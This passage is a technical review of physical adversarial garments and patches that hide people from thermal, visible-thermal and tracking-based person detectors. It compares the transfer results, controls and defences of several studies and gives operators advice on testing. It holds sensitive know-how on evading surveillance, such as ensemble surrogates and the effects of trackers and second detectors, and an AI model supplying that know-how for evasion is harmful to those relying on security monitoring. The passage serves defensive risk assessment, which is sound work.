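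In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a garment that works from several sides instead of a board. They optimized an arrangement of warm and cold areas against YOLOv3 and filmed five volunteers turning on the spot at distances of 3, 5 and 7 m. They had unusually good controls: ordinary clothing, a garment with a random arrangement, and one that made the whole covered area look cold. The table shows how far each garment lowered YOLOv3's AP.

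| Clothing | Digital test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized arrangement | 87.7% | 64.6% |
| Random arrangement | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| Uniformly cold | 30.1% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary | not tested | 4.0% |

The random arrangement produced a little under half of the optimized garment's physical effect. The uniformly cold garment was less effective than the random one, so hiding more heat does not make the attack stronger. Breaking up the body's warm shape seems to impair the detector more than darkening part of that shape.

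In the digital test, the YOLOv3 pattern lowered the AP of Deformable DETR by 13.7%, RetinaNet by 25.3% and Libra R-CNN, a variant of Faster R-CNN, by 32.7%. A random arrangement lowered YOLOv3's own AP by more than any of these amounts. The study has no random control for the other three detectors, so optimizing the pattern may have contributed little to their losses.

A pattern made on an ensemble of YOLOv2, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN did better. In the digital test, it lowered AP by 24.7% on Deformable DETR, 58.2% on RetinaNet and 66.9% on Libra R-CNN. As a garment, it achieved 16.2%, 40.4% and 51.9% on the same detectors. It worked least well against Deformable DETR, the only one of the three without a convolutional relative in the ensemble. Zhu, Hu and colleagues list transformer detectors as a limitation because they made their patterns on convolutional models.

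In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a few plain warm or cold blocks and optimized only their size, shape and position. Their digital tests show that occlusion can easily be mistaken for a successful attack. In the standard setting, optimized blocks hid 40.4% of people from YOLOv5, and random blocks placed without overlap hid 23.9%. With the largest and most numerous blocks, the figures were 89.9% and 88.4%, so optimization added almost nothing once the blocks covered enough of the body.

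The same study reports success rates on six detectors, from 49.4% on Faster R-CNN to 4.5% on DETR. It calls this a black-box test but does not state whether the researchers reused one set of blocks or searched for new ones against each detector. The figures therefore may not measure transfer. DETR's AP fell from 94.2 to 65.1, a much larger effect than would be expected from a 4.5% success rate.

### A thermal transfer matrix

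The widest comparison of thermal detectors is in Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Thermal Topology Collapse*. They optimized a single arrangement of cold areas to use on every person, rather than a new one for each image, and repeated this on each of nine detectors. All the detectors were trained on the same collection of thermal street images. A person counted as hidden when the detector's confidence fell below 0.5. The table shows some of the success rates, in per cent.

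| Pattern made on | on YOLOv3 | on Faster R-CNN | on DETR | on Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 62.42 | 60.20 | 14.30 | 26.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.56 | 89.91 | 10.20 | 28.21 |
| DETR | 72.22 | 80.00 | 20.20 | 42.86 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.15 | 53.49 | 23.26 | 23.24 |

Hu, Guo and colleagues conclude that patterns transfer well from transformers to convolutional detectors and poorly in the other direction. The DETR row seems to support this strongly, since the DETR pattern succeeds for 20.20% of people against DETR itself and 80.00% against Faster R-CNN.

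Another explanation, which the fractions behind these percentages suggest, is that the researchers counted transfer only on images in which the pattern had already fooled its surrogate. A rate of 20.20% corresponds to 20 people out of 99, and the DETR pattern's rates of exactly 80, 85 and 90% on the three R-CNN models correspond to 16, 17 and 18 people out of 20. The other rows fit the same scheme. Under this method, a weak pattern is tested only on a few people who are easy to hide, so its transfer looks excellent. Its success rate over all people could be far lower, and the rows are not comparable with each other or with other studies.

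The finding that DETR resists these patterns holds despite this problem. No pattern hid more than 23.26% of people from it, even though the test seems to have favoured the attacker. But this resistance may be specific to one set of images. New patterns optimized on LLVIP, a collection of night scenes, hid 61.54% of people from DETR and 72.22% from Deformable DETR.

Changing only the test images can affect the success rate as much as changing the detector. Hu, Guo and colleagues tested the pattern made for each detector on the original images against the same detector on four other image collections. The success rate on YOLOv3 ranged from 34.27% to 77.01%, compared with 62.42% on the original images. On YOLOX, another one-stage detector, it rose from 42.14% to between 73.15% and 94.29%. The detectors had been trained only on the original collection, so they may have given people in unfamiliar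 images lower confidence scores, which are easier to push below the detection threshold.

The matrix has no control with a random arrangement, but one comparison in the study hints at what such a control might show. Choosing the best of many randomly generated arrangements gave 55.41% on YOLOv3, only 7 points less than the full optimization. This is a more demanding baseline than a single random arrangement, but the result suggests that much of the effect does not require a precise fit to the detector.

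The team also reports a physical success rate of 92.59% at distances from 4.8 to 8.4 m. The victim detector was YOLOv3, the study's default surrogate, so this figure does not measure transfer between detectors.

### Physical transfer of a thermal garment

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, tested physical transfer. They optimized the arrangement of cold areas on a 3D model of a clothed person so that the pattern would work from every side. The surrogate was YOLOv9, fine-tuned on thermal images. In the digital test, the pattern hid the person in 86.38% of cases, compared with 38.19% for cold areas at random positions and 4.65% for ordinary clothing.

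The main physical test used 6,000 images taken from 100 videos, half of them filmed indoors, of volunteers turning on the spot. The volunteers stood at the same positions for each type of clothing. The table gives the success rates against YOLOv9.

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized arrangement | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| Random arrangement | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |

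If the optimized garment works in every image where the random one does, it also defeats the detector in about 73% of the remaining indoor images and 70% of the remaining outdoor ones. This is strong evidence of a real adversarial effect on the surrogate. However, Zhu, Huang and colleagues ignored detections with a confidence below 0.7, and their tests show that the garment's success rate falls as this threshold is lowered.

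They then tested the YOLOv9 pattern on nine other detectors, and did the same with an ensemble pattern made on Deformable DETR, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. The table shows both patterns' success rates, in per cent, against six of the nine detectors.

| Victim | YOLOv9 pattern, digital | YOLOv9 pattern, physical | Ensemble pattern, digital | Ensemble pattern, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 53.96 | 46.29 | 78.13 | 65.16 |
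| YOLOv8 | 58.36 | 50.11 | 80.28 | 68.33 |
| YOLOv11 | 50.28 | 41.91 | 76.01 | 62.55 |
| Mask R-CNN | 43.36 | 39.22 | 72.57 | 68.04 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.06 | 31.06 | 70.35 | 59.73 |
| DINO | 26.27 | 18.55 | 70.49 | 57.29 |

The other three victims, DETR, DDQ and DAB-DETR, are transformer detectors like DINO. In the digital test, the YOLOv9 pattern succeeded against them in 27.51% to 30.83% of cases, and the ensemble pattern succeeded in 73.42% to 81.03%.

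A garment that defeats its surrogate about four times out of five defeats the closely related YOLOv8 about half the time and DINO less than a fifth of the time. Some of the success on these other detectors may not be transfer. The study tested a random arrangement as a control on YOLOv9 but on none of the nine other victims. The control succeeded in 26.53% of indoor images, so the 18.55% on DINO is what one might expect from a garment with no adversarial effect. The 31.06% on Cascade R-CNN is only slightly above the control. YOLOv8's 50.11% is well above it and probably reflects real transfer, unless YOLOv8 is much more sensitive than YOLOv9 to random cold areas.

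These results also help show whether a transferred pattern loses more effectiveness than a white-box one between digital and physical tests, which visible-light studies have hardly addressed. The YOLOv9 pattern's success rate fell by between 4 and 9 points on the six victims in the table, and by 6 points indoors and 10 outdoors on YOLOv9 itself. The drop in points was therefore about the same whether or not the detector was the surrogate. But 8 points are a much larger share of a low success rate, and the rate against DINO fell by 29%. The comparison is only approximate because the digital and physical tests used different scenes and distances.

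The ensemble pattern's physical rates, between 57.29% and 68.33%, are more than twice the random control's rate on YOLOv9. They are the best evidence so far that one garment can hide people from several thermal detectors it was not optimized against.

However, these victims are related to the detectors in the ensemble. DINO, DDQ and DAB-DETR, like Deformable DETR, are transformer detectors descended from DETR. Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN extend Faster R-CNN, and the other YOLO models belong to the same family as YOLOv9. The gains follow these relationships. In the digital test, adding Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN to YOLOv9 raised success by 43 to 51 points on the transformers, by 29 to 30 on the R-CNN models and by 22 to 26 on the YOLO models, which were already related to the single surrogate, YOLOv9.

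Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest that the ensemble avoids overfitting to one model and captures weaknesses that different detectors share. Their results are equally compatible with a simpler explanation, that the pattern contains something that works against each of three detector families and therefore also works on other detectors in those families. They could distinguish the two by leaving one family out of the ensemble and testing the pattern on it. They also do not report how well the pattern works on the three detectors in the ensemble, so it is unknown how much less effective it is on other detectors.

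The further physical tests all target YOLOv9. At 5 m, the attack's success rate stayed above 77% from every direction. It was above 78% from 3 to 8 m and dropped quickly beyond that. When people standing crossed their arms, it fell from 81.06% to 60.79%. On days above about 30 °C, the pattern's cold areas came close to body temperature and the pattern lost contrast.

### Paired visible and thermal detectors

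Some systems point a visible-light camera and a thermal camera at the same scene. They can combine the two images before detection (early fusion), combine the features inside the network (mid-fusion) or merge the predictions (late fusion). They can also run two independent detectors, one for each image. To hide from these systems, a person needs a pattern that works in both colour and apparent temperature.

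In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), Zhu, Zeng and colleagues divided a garment into areas that carry colour and areas that differ in apparent temperature, and optimized both together. They made a pattern against each of four systems. Prob-E, Prob-M and Prob-L are closely related detectors with early, mid- and late fusion, and the fourth is a pair of independent YOLOv11 detectors. The table shows the patterns' digital success rates, in per cent, on these four systems.

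| Pattern made on | on Prob-E | on Prob-M | on Prob-L | on independent YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E | 100.0 | 99.0 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Prob-M | 81.8 | 100.0 | 39.0 | 0.4 |
| Prob-L | 92.8 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| Independent YOLOv11 | 61.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 98.4 |
| All four | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 96.2 |

Patterns made on fused detectors have no measurable effect on the independent YOLOv11 pair. They succeed in 0.4% to 1.0% of cases, about the same as plain clothing and a random arrangement, which succeed in at most 0.6% of cases on each of the two YOLOv11 detectors. The pattern made on YOLOv11 succeeds on the three fused detectors in 38.2% to 86.4% of cases.

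A plausible cause of this asymmetry is that a pattern can defeat a fused detector by spoiling the combined evidence, even if its effect on either image alone would not hide the person. Against an independent pair, it has to defeat each detector separately. The pair's rate of 98.4% for its own pattern is slightly lower than the rates for its two detectors, 98.8% and 99.4%, which suggests that the attack succeeded only when both missed the person.

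Results on four other systems that were not used in the optimization show that this cannot be the whole explanation. RPN-E and RPN-L are early- and late-fusion detectors from a 2016 design, AR-CNN uses mid-fusion, and the fourth system is an independent pair of Deformable DETR models.

| Pattern made on | on RPN-E | on AR-CNN | on RPN-L | on independent Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E | 95.4 | 67.8 | 96.2 | 48.6 |
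| Prob-M | 92.4 | 64.4 | 92.1 | 70.6 |
| Prob-L | 91.2 | 71.2 | 97.0 | 91.8 |
| Independent YOLOv11 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 78.6 | 70.4 |
| All four | 94.8 | 76.4 | 97.4 | 99.0 |

The fused patterns fail completely against independent YOLOv11 detectors but defeat independent Deformable DETR detectors in 48.6% to 91.8% of cases. Running two separate detectors was therefore not enough for protection, and something about the YOLOv11 models must have helped. In the purely thermal studies, by contrast, Deformable DETR was among the hardest detectors to fool with patterns made on other models.

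Patterns made on one fused detector often transfer very well to another, with success rates above 90% in nine of 15 cases. The lowest rate was 11.2%, for the Prob-E pattern on the closely related Prob-L. All four patterns made on a single system did well on RPN-E and RPN-L, which may simply be easy to fool. The random arrangement succeeded in 3.4% to 15.6% of cases on the three Prob detectors, but the study reports no such control for the four systems outside the optimization. If the random arrangement has a similarly small effect on those systems, most of the patterns' effect on them is real transfer.

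Zhu, Zeng and colleagues say that their ensemble, which weights each system's loss separately, improved success against unseen detectors. The largest improvement in the tables is on independent YOLOv11, where success rose from at most 1.0% with a fused pattern to 96.2% with the ensemble, but that system was part of the ensemble, so the result is white-box. On systems outside the ensemble, the ensemble beats the best single pattern by 0.4 percentage points on RPN-L, 5.2 on AR-CNN and 7.2 on independent Deformable DETR, and is 0.6 points worse on RPN-E.

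An attacker would not know in advance which single pattern works best on a given victim, so it is also fair to compare the ensemble with the average of the four single patterns. The ensemble beats that average by 3 points on RPN-E, 6 on RPN-L, 15 on AR-CNN and 29 on independent Deformable DETR. It mainly removes the risk of choosing a poor single pattern. As in the thermal study, the ensemble includes a counterpart to each outside system, here one with the same type of fusion.

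The garments were less effective in front of real cameras. The physical test used 5,220 image pairs of five volunteers, taken at distances of 2 to 15 m. Success rates on the three fused detectors ranged from 73.5% to 79.2%, while random arrangements stayed within two points of ordinary clothing. The garment evaded the visible YOLOv11 detector in 61.2% of cases and the thermal one in 64.4%. Both detectors missed the person in between 26% and 61% of cases, depending on how much these misses overlap. The optimization also used these systems, so the physical rates are not evidence of transfer.

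Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, exploit the assumption that both images show an object in the same place. Besides adding a patch, they move the object slightly in the thermal image, which weakens the match that fusion relies on. They intend this to represent the misalignment that arises when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times, but they create it in software by erasing the object and pasting it back elsewhere. A garment cannot move its wearer's heat, so this part of the attack would require access to the images or a fault in the cameras' timing.

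### Defences in thermal images

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) notes that research on patch defences has focused on visible images. The few thermal results differ widely in how much training helps.

Strack and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on images with random patches and taught it to detect the patches as a separate class. Against the attack from *HOTCOLD Block*, AP rose from 36.2 to 76.4. Against another attack, which optimizes a new shape and position for each image, it rose from 50.1 to 91.3. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. With the defence, the *HOTCOLD Block* pattern lowered AP only a few points more than random noise did, so most of the remaining loss came from covering the body. They concluded that thermal patches were less dangerous than earlier studies had implied. The test sets were small, with 154 people in one and 97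 images in the other.

Adversarial training produced similar gains in two other studies. In *HOTCOLD Block*, it raised AP under attack to 91.6, close to the 94.9 on clean images. Hu, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce their pattern's success rate on YOLOv3 from 86.21% to 28.16%. When they optimized a new pattern against the retrained detector, the success rate rose only to 36.89%, so the training had also removed much of the detector's weakness to a pattern it wasn't trained on.

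Zhu, Huang and colleagues found much smaller benefits. Adversarial training, the best of the nine defences they tried, reduced the success rate of their YOLOv9 pattern only from 86.38% to 75.10%. Training with random cold areas, which is similar to Strack and colleagues' approach, reduced it by 9 points.

The share of adversarial images used in training probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhu, Huang and colleagues used one adversarial image for every nine clean ones, because a larger share lowered AP on clean images by more than 10%. Hu, Guo and colleagues used five adversarial images for every clean one. This gave strong protection but may have lowered accuracy on clean images, which they do not report. The patterns also differ, since a garment optimized from all sides disturbs more of the body than a few blocks do.

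Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on paired systems against eight defences, including adversarial training and three methods designed for object detectors, and it still succeeded in at least 70% of cases. None of these tests used a pattern made on a different detector. Transferred patterns are usually weaker, so even a modest defence might stop more of them.

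## What weak transfer means when the attacker does not know the detector

Estimating the risk to a particular camera system requires judging how closely an attacker's surrogate is likely to match the real detector. The attacker may know nothing about the detector, know only its family, or know the exact public weights it runs on. Query-based attacks, such as the one in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026), need the detector's confidence scores, which someone walking past a camera cannot see.

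### Three levels of attacker knowledge

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), which introduced the repeating garment print AdvTexture, reports one physical experiment that covers all three levels. The researchers designed separate clothes to fool each of four detectors, then tested them on six detectors. The table shows the mean success rate in per cent, and each figure is based on 192 video frames.

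| Clothes made on | on YOLOv2 | on YOLOv3 | on Faster R-CNN | on Mask R-CNN | on RetinaNet | on Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 45.3 | 0.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 69.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7 | 35.9 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 57.5 |

An attacker who has the detector's exact weights can expect results similar to the four white-box results, which range from 70.1% to 93.0%. If the attacker knows only that the detector is a YOLO or an R-CNN model, the range is 51.8% to 87.3%, based on the six pairings of different detectors within those families. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector could get a result like that of any of the 20 pairings of different detectors, which range from 0% to 90.0%.

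The table has no row for ordinary clothing, but the YOLOv2 clothes are a rough control for Faster R-CNN. They never hid anyone from it, so a busy print of this type does not defeat that detector on its own, and the 87.3% that the Mask R-CNN clothes reach against it must be almost entirely transfer. The 52.6% from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3 is much better than AdvTexture's result in the digital test by Cheng and colleagues, probably because they shrank the print to the size of a patch.

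White-box tests are the right evidence when the attacker has the public weights and the operator runs them unchanged. But many operators fine-tune the model or choose their own confidence threshold and image size. The attacker's version is then similar to the deployed detector but not identical, so experiments on retrained and hardened copies become more relevant.

Knowing the detector's family is of limited help to an attacker, since most older patterns made on YOLOv2 have almost no effect on recent YOLO models. Training history may matter as much as architecture. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images and compared pairs that shared one property with pairs that did not. With one attack method, a shared backbone raised the success rate the most, by 22.34 percentage points.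 With the other, shared pretraining (21.25 points) and shared training data (19.03 points) mattered most. These attacks make faint changes to whole images, so the figures apply to printed patterns only by analogy, but they suggest that an attacker could be wrong about the architecture and still have a useful surrogate.

Tests across detector families are the best evidence for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, and the full range of results matters more than the mean.

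### Why a low average is no guarantee

The 20 pairings of different detectors in the AdvTexture table have a mean success rate of 41%, but only two fall between 30% and 50%. Six are below 5% and four are above 80%. An attacker who cannot test the clothes cannot know which of these cases applies, and may not learn that the clothes failed until a guard responds.

The operator doesn't know which surrogate the attacker used. A site that runs Faster R-CNN would have caught everyone in the YOLOv2 clothes, while a site that runs RetinaNet would have missed 90% of people in the Faster R-CNN clothes. The 41% figure doesn't describe either site, and it gives every detector and surrogate equal weight. Nobody has published figures on how often real sites use each detector or which surrogates real attackers would use.

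Average success rates can understate how many images are vulnerable to transferred attacks. Mamede and colleagues found that, across all pairs of different detectors, the mean success rate was 7.21% with one attack method and 19.52% with the other. Yet on average, 64.48% of images were vulnerable, meaning that at least one combination of method and surrogate produced a version that fooled the target. This count excluded surrogates that shared the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's.

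That figure would overstate a blind attacker's chance of success. It takes the best of 60 or 80 attempts per image, chosen after the results are known, while someone in a printed garment makes one attempt with one pattern. The figure still undermines the idea that a target with low average transfer is robust, because most of the images had a successful attack somewhere in the pool, although a single surrogate usually did not find it.

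### From missed frames to missed people

Most transfer studies score single images. A surveillance system records a person for seconds or minutes, and it often passes the detector's boxes to a tracker, software that links boxes from successive frames into one path per person. If an alarm goes off at the first "person" box, the pattern has to work in every frame, because a detector that misses the person in 90% of frames would still trigger the alarm.

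Trackers also keep an object for a while after the detector loses it. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied trackers for self-driving cars. A commonly recommended setting keeps a lost object for two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames per second, so an attack has to suppress a tracked object in 60 consecutive frames to erase it. Jia and colleagues concluded that this takes a success rate of at least 98% per frame, which no attack on detectors had reached at the time. If frames were independent, even an attack with a 98% rate would suppress the object throughout a given run of 60 frames only 30% of the time.

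Someone who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next, so misses come in runs, and the length of those runs matters more than the overall miss rate. Huang and colleagues measured the longest run of misses in each sequence at a simulated road junction, with a camera 4.5 m above the ground. With the AdvSerial print on YOLOv2, the median longest run was about 11 frames and the maximum about 29, both well short of 60 frames.

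The same tracker settings can also work against the operator. The recommended configuration filters out false alarms by starting a new track only after the detector has found the object in six consecutive frames. A person who enters the scene already wearing a pattern has no earlier track for the software to continue. If the detector finds this person in half of the frames, independently, the average wait for six detections in a row is about four seconds. If it finds them in a quarter of the frames, the average wait is about three minutes, and the person may be gone by then. Scattered detections may therefore never start a track, even though they are enough to trigger a simple alarm.

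Huang and colleagues tested AdvSerial and an earlier print, AdvReal, against four trackers. DeepSort and ByteTrack link boxes from a detector. QDTrack also learns to match a person's appearance between frames, and SiamRPN++ follows a marked region of the image without a detector. The table gives the percentage of failures and the longest gap in frames.

| Tracker | Failures, no pattern | Failures, AdvReal | Failures, AdvSerial | Longest gap, no pattern | Longest gap, AdvSerial |
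|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 7.69 | 28.62 | 56.72 | 10 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8.46 | 61.47 | 89.46 | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.62 | 36.92 | 29.23 | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62 | 4.62 | 6.15 | 6 | 8 |

ByteTrack failed in 89.46% of cases with a pattern, up from 8.46% without one, so a tracker does not necessarily make up for the detector's misses. QDTrack failed in only 29.23% of cases, and its longest gap did not change. It was also the only tracker on which the older AdvReal print did more damage than AdvSerial.

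The main text does not say which detector supplied the boxes to DeepSort and ByteTrack. If it was the surrogate, these are white-box results, and a transferred pattern could be far less effective. Not knowing the detector also makes it hard to compare the trackers. In their original versions, ByteTrack takes boxes from YOLOX, while QDTrack is built on Faster R-CNN, which has resisted YOLO patterns in most tests. If the team kept those defaults, QDTrack's advantage could come from its detector. Huang and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that QDTrack benefits from using earlier frames. The test also did not include a random print for comparison, and the main text does not define a tracking failure.

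SiamRPN++ shows the least effect, at 6.15%. The two percentages fit 6 and 8 frames out of 130, so the print may have made a difference in only two frames. But a tracker of this type can follow only a person whom an operator or a detector has already marked, so it cannot by itself find someone the detector missed.

### Combining two detectors

An operator can run two different detectors on the same footage and raise an alarm when either one finds a person. The person then goes undetected only in frames where both fail. In physical tests of a thermal garment that Zhu, Huang and colleagues developed using YOLOv9, for example, YOLOv8 missed the wearer 50.11% of the time and Cascade R-CNN 31.06% of the time.

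If the two detectors fail independently, both miss the person in 0.5011 × 0.3106 = 15.6% of cases. Nothing guarantees independence. If the misses never coincide, the joint rate is 0%. If Cascade R-CNN fails only where YOLOv8 also fails, the joint rate is 31.06%, and adding YOLOv8 gains nothing over Cascade R-CNN alone. For miss rates p and q, the joint rate depends on the correlation ρ between the failures:

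$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

If the detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the joint rate in the example is 22.5%. Some correlation is likely because both detectors process the same scene. Suppose the person faces the camera half of the time, and the detectors then miss them in 80% and 55% of frames. In the other half, the person stands side-on, and the detectors miss them in 20.22% and 7.12% of frames. The average miss rates are again 50.11% and 31.06%. Even if the detectors fail independently within each half, they both miss the person in 22.7% of all frames.

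A pattern made to fool several detectors reduces the benefit further. The ensemble garment from the same study raises the two miss rates to 68.33% and 59.73%. If the detectors failed independently, both would miss 40.8% of the time. Without assuming independence, the joint miss rate must be between 28.1%, the amount by which the sum of the two rates exceeds 100%, and 59.73%, the lower of the two rates.

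Researchers seldom report how often both detectors fail at once, although they could count this from footage they already have. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested a visible and a thermal YOLOv11 detector with real cameras. If the two failed independently, both would fail at once 39.4% of the time. That estimate is doubtful because the team optimized the garment to defeat both detectors together.

The AdvTexture clothes give the best support for mixing detector families. Depending on the clothes, YOLOv3 alone missed up to 70.1% of people and Faster R-CNN alone missed up to 93.0%. The two can't both miss a person more often than the better one does alone, so they would have failed together at most 35.9% of the time for any of the four sets of clothes, and never for those made on YOLOv2. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet would have been a poor pair, because they would have failed together at least 83%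 of the time against the Faster R-CNN clothes. An operator can't tell from a detector's name how much it will help as a second detector, and every additional detector adds its own false alarms.

A second camera may help more, because it views the person from another side. Huang and colleagues recommend cameras with overlapping views, and their physical test supports this, since their print failed almost completely from some directions behind the wearer. Their advice to tilt cameras more than 45 degrees downwards has weaker support. In their simulation, the attack succeeded almost every time at angles up to 60 degrees, and its success rate fell to about 57% only between 80 and 90 degrees, when the camera was nearly overhead.

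### Does keeping the detector secret help?

One reading of the evidence is that poor transfer makes the threat small. Someone who prints an old published pattern and walks past a current detector will probably be detected. Printing and movement weaken the pattern further. The attacker also cannot test the pattern on the real system beforehand, and may face serious consequences if it fails.

The other reading is that transfer is improving, so keeping the detector secret is a weak defence. Three 2026 papers, on AdvSerial, the thermal ensemble garment and Yan and colleagues' TriPatch method, report substantial transfer to at least some unseen detectors. Their tests have gaps, so it is too early to say that patterns now work on every detector. But the best patterns clearly transfer better than those of 2019, and an operator also has to plan for the patterns of the next few years.

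The AdvTexture table gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. The mean success rate is 81% when the attacker has the exact detector, 67% when only the family is right, and 41% over all pairings of different detectors. Hiding the model would have roughly halved the attacker's success on average, for detectors of that period. Secrecy takes little effort, so there is no reason to publish the name and version of a deployed detector. But a leaked tender document or a lucky guess removes the benefit, and the operator may never find out. A risk assessment should therefore treat secrecy as lowering the odds that an attack succeeds, and should still cover the case where the attacker's surrogate is a good match.

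### What a defender should test

Unlike the attacker, the operator can test the real system. The test should use the version in service, with its own weights, confidence threshold, image size, compression and tracker. A result for the public model with the same name is not a substitute. The operator should repeat the test after every update.

The patterns should come from several surrogates and several attack methods, because a defence can do much worse against one attack than another. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) presents a benchmark of 94 patches from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, applied to 94,000 images. With SAC, a defence that locates and removes patches, AP was 48.89 against T-SEA patches but only 4.17 against a rectangular cloak pattern. A vendor who had tested only T-SEA would have missed the worse failure. When the researchers retrained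 SAC on their varied collection, excluding the cloak pattern, its AP against that pattern rose to 71.29. Most of the defences also did little against natural-looking patches.

Defences can harm ordinary detection too, so the test needs footage without any pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that one defence, DIFFender, lowered the AP of Deformable DETR on clean images from 92.23 to 76.31. The benchmark also includes attackers who fully know the defence. Passing a test with transferred patterns does not show that a defence would stop these attackers, so a site that could face one needs a separate white-box test.

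Each adversarial pattern needs a matching control, and a plain grey patch lacks the colours and edges of a print. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses a closer match for its camouflage of single-coloured cells, measuring transfer against a random arrangement of cells in the same colours. Changing the background also changed the detector's AP on these random patterns, so the control must be tested in every scene and lighting condition used for the adversarial pattern.

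Each trial should be a complete pass through the scene, from when a person enters until they leave, because frames from the same video are not independent. If the system raises the alarm in all of 20 passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For each pass, the operator should record whether the alarm went off, how long it took, and the longest gap in the track. Where two detectors or cameras cover the same area, the operator should also record when both missed the person at the same moment, because how often this happens cannot be calculated from the separate miss rates.
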